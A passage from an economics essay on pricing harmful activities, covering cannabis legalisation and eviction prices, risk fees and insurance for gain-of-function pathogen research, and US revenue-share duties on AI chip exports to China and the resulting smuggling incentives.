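Becker and colleagues find that enforcing a ban does more harm than good if demand is inelastic and another gram of a drug still benefits society after counting the harm to others. This holds even if policing costs the government nothing. With an elasticity of one-half, enforcement is worthwhile only if the harm to others is more than twice what the drug is worth to its users. By contrast, a tax is worthwhile as soon as there is any harm to others, at least if collecting it is free and a dollar of revenue is worth a dollar to society.

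They also argue that a tax can reduce consumption more than the best possible ban. Suppose a drug costs $10 to make legally, and the best ban a government can justify raises dealers' costs to $30. The government could legalise the drug, keep the same threat against unlicensed sellers and set a tax just under $20. Licensed firms would then undercut the dealers, who would have to leave the market or get licences themselves. Consumption would stay about the same, but the police would have far fewer people to catch and punish. The government could then afford to toughen the threat until selling illegally cost $40, and raise the tax to nearly $30. Under a ban, raising the price that far would have cost too much, because dealers would still have supplied the whole market.

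The threat has to be credible, but many illegal sellers are judgment-proof (too poor to pay a large fine). Becker and colleagues note that the government would have to imprison such sellers or punish them in some other costly way. They also assume that legalising a drug doesn't make many more people want it, and admit that the evidence on this is unclear.

Auriol and colleagues expect legalisation to increase consumption, whereas Becker and colleagues think legalisation could reduce it. They differ partly because they assume different levels of competition among dealers. If dealers already charge only their costs, a legal price can match theirs without attracting new users. But if a few dealers have kept prices high, driving them out requires a lower price, which increases consumption. A regulator considering a cheap licence should therefore find out how far illegal suppliers' prices exceed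 their costs, because that largely determines how much the activity will grow.

Market power also complicates enforcement. Auriol and Mesnard warn that breaking up established smuggling networks may create smaller ones that compete on price, and cite research suggesting this happened with cocaine in the United States in the 1980s. Becker and colleagues recommend concentrating on small, weak suppliers, because driving them out raises the price, whereas pursuing the most efficient ones mainly reduces their profits. This advice is uncomfortable for a government mainly worried about organised crime, but it matters less once the government sells licences at the eviction price, which depends on illegal suppliers' costs, not their number.

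### Canada after legalisation

Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018. In Quebec, a state-owned chain first charged C$8 to C$10 a gram, close to what dealers had charged before. Politicians there expected this to end illegal sales. By March 2019, the average illegal price that users reported had fallen below C$6, as Auriol and colleagues would predict. The chain's shops also ran so short of cannabis that they opened only from Wednesday to Sunday. Across Canada, more than 40% of consumers still relied on the illegal market in the third quarter of 2019.

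The legal market has since done much better. Health Canada, the federal health department, asks people who used cannabis in the past year where they usually get it. According to mg Magazine's *Health Canada releases New Data on Cannabis Use*, the share who named a legal source rose from 37% in 2019 to 72% in 2024, while the share who named an illegal source fell from 16% to 3%.

The 3% probably understates the size of the illegal market. Marijuana Moment (2024), which covered the same survey of 11,666 people, describes the answers as users' "usual source", so someone who buys a gram a month counts as much as someone who smokes every day. The two groups also add up to only three-quarters of users, and some of the rest may have used cannabis that originally came from either kind of seller, such as cannabis from a friend. For 2019, the survey's 16% was already far below the other estimate of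 more than 40%. But the shift towards legal sellers is too large to be explained by these problems alone.

Cannabis use in Canada has risen, but by much less than the eviction-price calculations for the United States would suggest. Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024* found that 26% of people aged 16 and over had used cannabis for non-medical reasons in the past year, up from 22% in 2018. Most of the increase had happened by 2020. The department's newer *Canadian Substance Use Survey*, run from January 2025 to January 2026, found that 9% of people used cannabis daily or almost daily, about the same as in 2023, and that use had fallen among people aged 15 to 24.

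These surveys count users, whereas the model predicts how much cannabis people consume, and existing users may have started buying more. On a similar measure, Colorado and Oregon had increases of more than half, compared with less than a fifth in Canada. The share of people who had used cannabis in the past year rose from 10.4% to 16.6% in Colorado between 2011–12 and 2014–15, and from 12.4% to 19.2% in Oregon between 2013–14 and 2016–17.

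It's hard to say how much of Canada's shift came from prices. Auriol and colleagues blame the slow start on shortages and poor quality as well as pricing, and report that the authorities later put more effort into quality. Canada's experience still shows that matching the old illegal price isn't enough at first, and that legal sellers can win most customers within about six years without a very large rise in the number of users.

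### When more sales mean more harm

A low licensed price may increase total harm if most of the harm comes from the activity itself. At the baseline eviction price for American cannabis, consumption rises by 53% to 92%. Total harm then falls only if a legal ounce does less than about 65% of the harm of an illegal one at the low end of that range, or less than about 52% at the high end. Legal cannabis could well meet this condition, since much of the harm from illegal sales comes from violence, contaminated products and dealers who are willing to sell to children. An activity that is just as dangerous when the operator has a licence is much less likely to meet it.

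Auriol and colleagues accept this. In their model, a government that cares only about harm should keep the ban if it thinks legal use does at least as much harm as illegal use. Otherwise, they recommend increasing enforcement when legalising. Tougher action against dealers raises the eviction price, so the government can charge more and consumption grows less. They therefore argue that legalisation and repression work best together, although politicians usually present them as alternatives.

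This answer works in the model, as the last row of the table shows, but legalisation can make enforcement harder. Under prohibition, the probability of being arrested for possessing cannabis in the United States was about 1%. Auriol and colleagues assume that it falls to 0.1% after legalisation, because illegal cannabis is difficult to pick out once people can carry the legal kind. Keeping it at 1% would double the eviction price, from $98 to $197, but they consider that much enforcement expensive. They also expect very large fines to clog the courts, since many buyers could not pay. They prefer putting pressure on dealers and improving the legal product.

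Better quality helps legal sellers only if buyers notice it. In Health Canada's 2024 survey, only 37% of people knew that legal cannabis had been tested for contaminants, and a third did not know how to recognise a legal shop. Legal status is easier to check with visas, because an employer can ask to see one. For any hazardous activity, a licence that customers and inspectors can check quickly would make unlicensed operators easier to detect, which would let the regulator charge more.

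## Dangerous pathogen research: harm the operator cannot pay for

A cannabis dealer does a limited amount of harm with each sale, but a laboratory that let a new influenza virus escape could kill millions of people. Even the richest university is judgment-proof for a risk of this size, because it could never pay for the damage.

In 2012 several research groups reported experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as stand-ins for people. Supporters said the work would help develop vaccines and spot dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone would copy it deliberately. In 2014 the United States government stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research.

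### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated how many deaths such research might cause. In American laboratories registered to handle especially dangerous agents, staff working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year). That is about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Models of influenza outbreaks put the chance that an infected worker would start a global spread at roughly 5% to 60%. Together these figures give a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year.

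Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new virus would kill at least 1% of the people it infected and at most 60%, roughly the death rate among recorded human cases of H5N1. They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Their text gives 2 million deaths for the mildest pandemic, which seems to be a slip. Their inputs give about 17 million, and their figure of 2,000 expected deaths implies about 20 million.

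Records from a federal research institute pointed to a higher risk. Its level 3 staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 years of full-time work. On that basis, each full-time worker would cause between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered these numbers as an illustration for others to correct. The estimate may be too high, because this research usually takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It could also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other containment levels, while all four infections happened at level 3.

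### The dispute over the probability

Ron Fouchier had run one of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC, a hospital and research centre in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he used the same American accident records but adjusted them for his laboratory's precautions. The two critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby, answered him in the same journal on the same day in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

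| Fouchier's adjustment | Effect on the risk | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | Starts below 1 infection per 70,000 person-years | Too few records to support a lower rate for viruses |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times lower | The factor is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times lower | Many staff in the accident records already had such protection |
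| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 times lower | The drugs may not work against a new strain |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 times lower | Probably 5 to 8 times lower |
| Quarantine | 100 times lower | Useless if nobody notices the infection |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets | 2 times lower | Contradicts the reason for using ferrets |

Fouchier concluded that a laboratory with ten staff would cause an infection that spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years, about 40 million times less often than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures suggest.

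Most of the objections seem right. If nothing has happened in *n* laboratory-years, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate still runs up to 3/*n*. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. Fouchier also treated the precautions as independent. The drugs and the quarantine together reduce his estimate by a factor of 500, but both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If staff miss one exposure in ten, they can't cut the risk by more than a factor of ten with these two precautions.

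Lipsitch and Inglesby also pointed to three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, in which dangerous material left a secure laboratory because staff thought it was harmless. Good equipment in that laboratory does not protect people in the laboratory that receives the material. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that an impartial assessor should give Fouchier's laboratory some credit for its precautions, but did not say how much.

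The American government commissioned a separate assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. The top of that range for the whole country equals the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for one laboratory. The consultants thought deliberate misuse was about as serious a risk as accidents.

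### Charging laboratories for the risk

Gryphon Scientific put numbers on the risks but described the benefits only in words, which made the two hard to compare. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed that funders add a project's expected harm to its cost. Grant reviewers already compare uncertain benefits with known costs, so they would not have to put a dollar value on the science. A project that needs $1 million and has an expected harm of $3 million would have to look as promising as a safe project that costs $4 million.

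A public body could set the charge by estimating the expected deaths and multiplying them by the value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend to prevent one death on average. The laboratory pays that sum before it does the work, so the charge is a Pigouvian licence fee. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, suggested giving the money to the agencies that would respond to a pandemic. It left open whether other countries should get a share, given that the risk is global.

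The other way is compulsory insurance. The law would make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to insure against claims. The premium then acts as the price. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, whereas a public body faces lobbying and has no profits at stake. Insurers can also charge a laboratory less if it has better equipment. Negligence can be very hard to prove. When foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England in 2007 because of badly maintained drains, prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, and farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost.

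Insurance works less well for deliberate misuse. If terrorists used a published method, a court would struggle to decide which laboratory was liable. A central fee doesn't have this problem because the laboratory pays in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues don't propose a dollar amount, so the figures below are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a pandemic would kill 20 million people and that the authority values each life at $1 million. The last column shows the premium, excluding the insurer's expenses and profit, if the law limits liability to $10 billion.

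| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Expected deaths | Fee for the full harm | Premium with a $10 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | $20 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $2 billion | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | $200 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 20 | $20 million | $10,000 |
| 1 in 33 billion | 0.0006 | $600 | 30 cents |

A tenfold change in the probability changes the charge tenfold. This may make no practical difference to the full fee, since no laboratory would pay either $2 billion or $200 million and both would amount to a ban. With the liability limit, the same change can determine whether a project goes ahead. A funder willing to spend $500,000 to cover the risk would reject the project at a premium of $1 million and accept it at $100,000. At Fouchier's probability, the full fee and the premium are both too small to affect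 anyone's decision.

The limit makes insurance possible but far too cheap. In this example the pandemic does $20 trillion of harm, so a $10 billion limit covers one two-thousandth of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept a limit because the largest insurers couldn't survive a claim for a global pandemic. They want a regulator to handle the most extreme risks, and they hope a high enough limit would still make laboratories more careful.

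Farquhar and colleagues use as a precedent the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy as much insurance as the market offers. Its current version also makes the operators jointly responsible for more than $10 billion beyond that. But operators don't have to set this money aside in advance, so a bad enough accident could hit the whole industry at once. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer source of money, because investors put up the money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens.

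Pielke, in *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers agreed to cover it. Insurers' refusal would then be a reason to stop the research, whereas Farquhar and colleagues treat it as an obstacle for the government to remove. Pielke's rule is stricter if the insurance has to cover the full harm, but with a low liability limit, an insurer could profitably cover research that does more harm than good.

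Charging for risk could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, or having the central assessor ignore recent accidents. Either rule would protect reporting but stop prices from reflecting some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous.

### Why fines fail

Suppose a university has $1 billion in assets and runs research with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year. If the government takes all of those assets after a disaster, the university's expected loss is only $100,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety, even if another $1 million would halve the risk.

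Dividing the fine by the probability of detection only raises a fine that the university already can't pay. A licence fee avoids part of this problem, but the university's assets also limit the fine for working without a licence. The highest enforceable fee for this university is $1 billion if detection is certain, but only $250 million, one-eighth of the expected harm, if the chance of detection is 25%.

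A government that rarely inspects firms might try to compensate by threatening offenders with ruinous fines. *Pigou, Becker and the Regulation of Punishment-Proof Firms* (Davidson, Martin and Wilson, 2012) identifies a less obvious drawback of this approach. In its model, firms borrow money to produce, and some face higher compliance costs than others. Firms break the rules if complying would cost them more than the expected fine, and lenders can't tell which firms these are.

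An offender can pay a modest fine and still repay its lenders. A ruinous fine leaves too little to repay them in full, because the government collects first. Offenders then borrow too much, since they pay the interest on an extra dollar only if they aren't caught. At an interest rate of 10% and an inspection rate of 20%, borrowing another $100 costs an offender $8 a year on average instead of $10.

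Honest firms also pay more interest. Suppose half the firms break the rules, inspectors catch a fifth of those, and lenders lose $30 of every $100 they lent to the firms that are caught. Lenders then lose an average of $3 per $100 lent across the industry, so they charge every firm $3 more in interest for every $100 borrowed.

When inspections are cheap, the best policy in the model is to inspect often and keep fines low enough for firms to pay. The expected fine should then be somewhat below the harm, as in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis. When inspections are expensive, it is better to inspect rarely and set fines that would bankrupt firms, because the savings on inspections outweigh the damage to lending. For some fines in between, some offenders borrow so much that a fine would bankrupt them, while otherwise identical offenders borrow less and stay solvent. Davidson and colleagues find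 that even this mixture can be the best available outcome.

High inspection costs are a weak argument for ruinous fines in pathogen research. If the probability of inspection is 1 in 50, the fine must be $500 million to have an expected value of $10 million, and the laboratory must be able to pay it. A smaller laboratory can lose only what it has, so the fine would deter it much less, and an inspection after a virus has escaped can't undo the escape. The effect on borrowing also matters less for universities, which rely largely on grants, than for biotechnology companies.

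### Permission before the activity starts

A regulator can instead require permission before anyone uses a discovery. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, worked out when this is better than a penalty. In their model, a firm decides how much to spend on research before anyone knows whether the result will be harmful. If the research succeeds, the firm chooses how widely to use the result. Wider use brings more profit, but also does more damage if the innovation is harmful. A beneficial innovation is worth more to society than to the firm.

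The regulator has the same chance of finding conclusive evidence under every policy. Lenient authorisation allows an innovation unless tests show it is harmful, while strict authorisation allows it only if tests show it is beneficial. This table shows what happens to an innovation under each policy, and when each policy is best if firms have limited assets.

| Policy | If evidence shows harm | If evidence is inconclusive | Best when harm is |
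|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Allowed | Allowed | Very unlikely |
| Penalties afterwards | The firm may pay a fine | No fine | Moderately likely |
| Lenient authorisation | Forbidden | Allowed | At the upper end of moderately likely, where it does as well as penalties |
| Strict authorisation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Very likely |

If fines have no upper limit, authorisation is never the best policy. The regulator should leave firms alone when harm is unlikely enough and otherwise use penalties that become tougher as harm becomes more likely. Penalties can be more precise than authorisation, which is a yes-or-no decision, because the regulator can set no fine up to a certain scale and a prohibitive one beyond it.

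Limited assets remove this advantage. Suppose a firm can use a harmful discovery on a small scale for a profit of $2 million and no fine, or on a large scale for $10 million. The regulator has a 50% chance of proving the harm afterwards. A fine of more than $16 million would make small-scale use more profitable on average. But if the firm can pay at most $12 million, large-scale use still earns it $4 million on average. The fine then fails at marginal deterrence because it doesn't give the firm a reason to choose the less harmful option.

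Strict and lenient authorisation treat an innovation differently only when the evidence is inconclusive. Leaving aside the effect on research spending, strict authorisation is better when such innovations do more harm than good on average. Suppose an experiment would bring $10 million of benefits but might cause a $50 billion disaster, and tests can't settle whether it would. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $50 million and the regulator should refuse. If it is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $5 million and the regulator should allow the experiment. Requiring permission therefore doesn't avoid the dispute over probabilities, but the regulator needs less precision, because any probability above 1 in 5,000 leads to the same refusal.

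Strict rules also discourage useful research, because firms can't know in advance whether their results will pass. Immordino and colleagues cite the 1960s, when the United States tightened its drug rules. Over the decade, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold there but only threefold in Britain. In their model, leaving innovation completely unregulated would never be the best policy if research cost nothing.

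Regulators may also take bribes. In *Corruption and the Regulation of Innovation*, De Chiara and Manna (2019) found that corruption does more damage under lenient authorisation. A firm can pay an official to hide evidence of harm, and the harmful product then reaches the market. Firms also spend more on risky research because they expect to avoid the consequences.

Under strict authorisation, an official can instead demand payment from a firm by threatening to hide evidence that its product is safe. The official takes part of the profit, but no harmful product gets through. This kind of corruption can help society because it discourages firms from investing too much in risky research. That benefit depends on De Chiara and Manna's assumption that firms receive the gains from their research and ignore the harm it does. The assumption probably doesn't apply to public health research, where most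 of the benefits go to others.

Companies can put pressure on regulators without making illegal payments. De Chiara and Manna report that 26 of 107 doctors who voted on American drug advisory committees between 2013 and 2016 later received more than $100,000 from the drugmakers concerned or their competitors.

The result changes if the regulator can set a tax that depends on the evidence. De Chiara and Manna find that lenient authorisation is then always best, because the regulator can tax proven products lightly and unproven ones heavily enough to keep them off the market. This resembles a licence fee that falls as the operator supplies better evidence of safety. An operator's limited assets matter less here than with a fine, because a firm that can't pay in advance doesn't get permission.

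### When conditions or prohibition beat a price

A fee per laboratory-year gives a laboratory no reason to buy sealed cabinets unless buying them lowers the fee. To set the discount, someone has to know how much the cabinets reduce the risk, which Fouchier and his critics couldn't agree on. An inspector who doesn't know whether the cabinets halve the chance of an escape or cut it tenfold can still check that they are installed and that staff use them. Permission subject to safety conditions is therefore better than a price when precautions are easy to check but their effect is hard to measure. This may often be true of AI safeguards. But the benefits must still be likely to exceed the remaining risk, and the regulator must be able to stop laboratories that ignore the conditions.

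Prohibition is better when the remaining risk exceeds the benefits at every probability the regulator takes seriously. A fee for the full harm would also stop such work, but only if the regulator could enforce it. Laboratories would have a strong reason to argue for a lower estimate of the harm, and a lower fee would let the work continue.

The regulator should count only the benefits that safer research can't provide. Lipsitch and Inglesby stressed that money taken from dangerous influenza experiments would go to other work on influenza. If a dangerous experiment is worth $10 million and a safe alternative that costs the same is worth $8 million, the regulator should compare the risk with the $2 million difference.

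Farquhar and colleagues object to fixed bans on research techniques because more important research justifies more risk. They cite the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Critics had said it promised only vague benefits, but the researchers who did the work later said it had helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. This is a good reason to allow exceptions, but a weaker one when a single accident could kill millions. A price can still work well where the worst accident is small enough for insurers to cover, as with many animal diseases.

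### United States policy in 2026

The United States now combines a ban with case-by-case approval and doesn't charge for the risk. A policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that borderline projects can still get funding after the institution and the government have reviewed their risks, benefits and precautions. An independent body outside the funding agency must also review these projects. Agencies have 120 days, until November, to issue detailed guidance.

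Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and the revival of the 1918 virus. Other scientists are less satisfied with its wording. Lipsitch warns in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so a vague ban can stop work that poses little risk of a pandemic.

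Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new federal life science money for up to five years. This can deter a laboratory with few assets. A laboratory that has $2 million and receives $5 million a year in federal grants could lose $25 million over five years, far more than it could pay in fines. But the threat does little to deter a privately funded company. The government also wants to control privately funded research, which would require a new law from Congress.

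## United States export licences for AI chips: a share of revenue as the price

Since 2025, the United States has asked chip makers to pay for permission to sell AI chips to China, although it charges nothing for permission to do risky pathogen research. The chips train and run AI models, and American law restricts their export partly because they could strengthen China's armed forces. Sellers need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and the government has set the licence's price as a percentage of the sale.

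### From 15% to 25%

In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. It later reversed that decision, and in August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. President Trump said at a news conference that he had first asked for 20%, according to the Tax Policy Center.

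No regulation required the payment. According to an Nvidia filing quoted by Capital Brief, officials had expressed an "expectation" of a 15% share, and Nvidia had received licences but had not yet shipped any H20s under them. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if political problems were resolved. The government would have received $300 million to $750 million of that.

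According to the legal news site JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, later told members of Congress that Trump had asked for 50%, that he himself had suggested 15%, and that Trump had decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang also said Nvidia would pay the same 25% on its even more advanced Blackwell chips if the government allowed their sale and asked for it.

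The government collects the 25% as an import duty, which Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so the duty applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses are exempt. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export. The proclamation rules out such refunds, which would have cancelled the charge on chips bound for China.

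The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau (BIS) would refuse licences to export the H200 and similar chips to China. BIS now decides case by case, but only for chips shipped from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample there. It still presumes that it will refuse chips sent to China directly from Taiwan, so these chips must go through the United States first.

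The exporter must also certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This cap rises with a chip's American sales, regardless of how much harm the chip could do in China.

### Few chips reach the mainland

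BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that Beijing had not formally approved the imports. In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first significant deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

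Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report from November, says that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the quarter ending 25 October and planned no more shipments. Nvidia did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, though several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

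Known deliveries to Chinese companies by late 2026 therefore seem to be in the tens of thousands, although the figures don't fit together well. Files released by a House committee in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s, fewer than the 600,000 Reuters reported in Hong Kong alone. If the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales had included all 600,000, they would have cost at most $4,000 each, which seems far too low. The $2.4 billion also covers other Hopper products, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia may not have counted most of the 600,000 as sales in that quarter.

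Beijing's restrictions probably held back sales more than the 25% charge did, so the episode provides little evidence of how Chinese buyers respond to the price.

### A percentage compared with a fee on computing power

A percentage charge rises with the price buyers are willing to pay. A government worried about military uses could instead charge a fixed fee per unit of computing power. The information needed for such a fee already exists, because BIS uses a performance score to decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review, and the American laboratories check that score.

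A hypothetical chip has a performance score of 10,000 and sells for $20,000. A 25% share of revenue and a fee of 50 cents per point each come to $5,000. The table shows how the two charges change with the market, assuming that customs officers value each chip at its sale price and that neither charge affects that price.

| Situation | Sale price | 25% share | Fee of 50 cents per point |
|---|---|---|---|
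| Starting point | $20,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| A shortage raises the price | $30,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| Competition lowers the price | $12,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| A new chip has twice the performance | $24,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |

The shortage and the competition change the percentage charge without changing what the chip can do. The new chip does twice as much computing, but the percentage charge rises by only a fifth. If chips keep improving faster than their prices rise, a constant percentage makes each unit of computing cheaper to license every year.

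A fee set as a share of revenue is somewhat related to harm, because buyers usually pay more for a more capable chip. A fee on computing power would also be crude, because a chip used to design missiles would cost as much to license as an equally powerful one used to recommend videos. To reflect that difference, the fee would have to depend on the buyer and the use, which are much harder to check than performance.

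The two charges also affect sales differently. Suppose the chip costs $4,000 to make, its maker has no close competitor, and without a charge the maker would sell 100,000 chips at $20,000 each. Demand falls linearly as the price rises, reaching zero at $36,000. The maker sets the price that maximizes its profit after the charge.

| Charge | Most profitable price | Chips sold | Government revenue |
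|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 25% share | $20,667 | 95,800 | $495 million |
| Fee of $5,000 per chip | $22,500 | 84,400 | $422 million |

The percentage raises more money than the fixed fee and reduces sales by only about 4%, compared with 16%. With a percentage, raising the price also raises the payment to the government, so the maker passes less of the charge on to buyers. The percentage therefore suits a finance ministry, but a regulator who wants fewer chips in foreign military laboratories should prefer the fixed fee.

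### The legal objections

Two provisions of American law make it difficult to charge anything for an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes on goods exported from any state.

From the start, the 15% arrangement faced objections under both the ban on fees and the Export Clause. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the ban appeared to cover it, and a BIS official said the licences didn't mention the payment. The arrangement had a better defence against the Export Clause. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* explains that many of the chips are exported from Taiwan, so they may not count as exports from an American state.

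Collecting the 25% as an import duty gives the government an answer to the ban on fees, because the duty is imposed under a different law. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that this power includes charging licence fees on imports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) lists further arguments supporters could make. The duty might fall on some chips that stay in the United States, and it wouldn't apply to chips made there and sold to China, so it could encourage domestic production.

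These arguments look weak beside the exemptions, which cover nearly every domestic use. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that in practice the duty applies only to chips that BIS requires to enter the country before they go to China. She works for a legal advocacy group and wants the charge struck down, but the Congressional Research Service raises the same problem. It also doesn't help the government that Trump announced the 25% fee two weeks before the Commerce Secretary delivered the report on imports that is supposed to justify it.

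Sending the chips through the United States also weakens the government's defence against an Export Clause challenge, because they now leave for China from American soil. The government can reply that it collects the money when the chips arrive in the United States. But the Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because they burdened exporting, even though they weren't charges on the goods themselves.

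The Export Clause allows a charge that pays for a government service, such as the use of a public port, if the charge reasonably matches the service. A percentage of a chip's value doesn't meet that test, and a law professor quoted by Fortune (2025) couldn't see how the earlier 15% charge could qualify.

A fee based on military harm would probably fail for the same reason, since the harm a chip might do has little to do with what it costs BIS to review an application. Congress could repeal the ban on licence fees, but it can't override the Export Clause. Caps, conditions and refusals are therefore legally safer ways to limit the harm from exported chips than a Pigouvian fee.

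As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no court decision on what the ban on licence fees covers. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in January 2026, but only to see company records. Dong thinks rival chip makers, cloud companies, American customers and states that tax Nvidia's profits could sue.

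The argument continued in Congress in December 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of inventing the import duty to get around the Constitution after Nvidia's chief lawyer objected to the original plan. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports Meeks's account of the lawyer's testimony.

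### Smuggling and the chance of detection

The charge also has a practical limit, because companies may buy smuggled chips if licensed ones cost too much. Unlike a cannabis dealer, a chip smuggler has to get his product from the same manufacturer as his legal competitors. Without an extra charge on licensed chips, he would pay the same price plus the cost of smuggling and couldn't undercut them, but the 25% duty makes it possible for him to compete.

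The chip in the example costs $25,000 with the duty if the seller passes all of it on. A smuggler who buys one for $20,000 and spends $1,500 on transport and false paperwork can sell it at the licensed price and make $3,500. If the authorities catch him, he loses the $25,000 sale and pays a fine of, say, $10,000. Smuggling therefore stops being profitable on average once the probability of detection reaches 10%. This calculation doesn't apply to a company that BIS rejects or one that wants a Blackwell chip, because neither can get the chip it wants under licence.

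It's difficult to tell whether the real detection probability is above or below such a threshold. Prosecutions show which smugglers the authorities caught, but not how many they missed. If the number of cases doubles, smuggling may have doubled, or investigators may have become twice as good at finding it. More staff at BIS would probably also lead to more cases, but the share of smugglers who still get through would remain unknown.

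A regulator therefore needs an estimate of all smuggled chips, including those nobody found. If the authorities seize 5,000 chips in a year, that is 25% of a true total of 20,000 but only 2.5% of a total of 200,000. In the example, smuggling loses money at the first seizure rate and is profitable at the second.

One way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to subtract the chips in known data centres from recorded exports. But this would count chips in storage as smuggled, and the stock reported in Hong Kong suggests how large the error could be. Counting the chips that resellers advertise avoids this problem, but it may count the same chip more than once if several resellers offer it, and it misses private deals.

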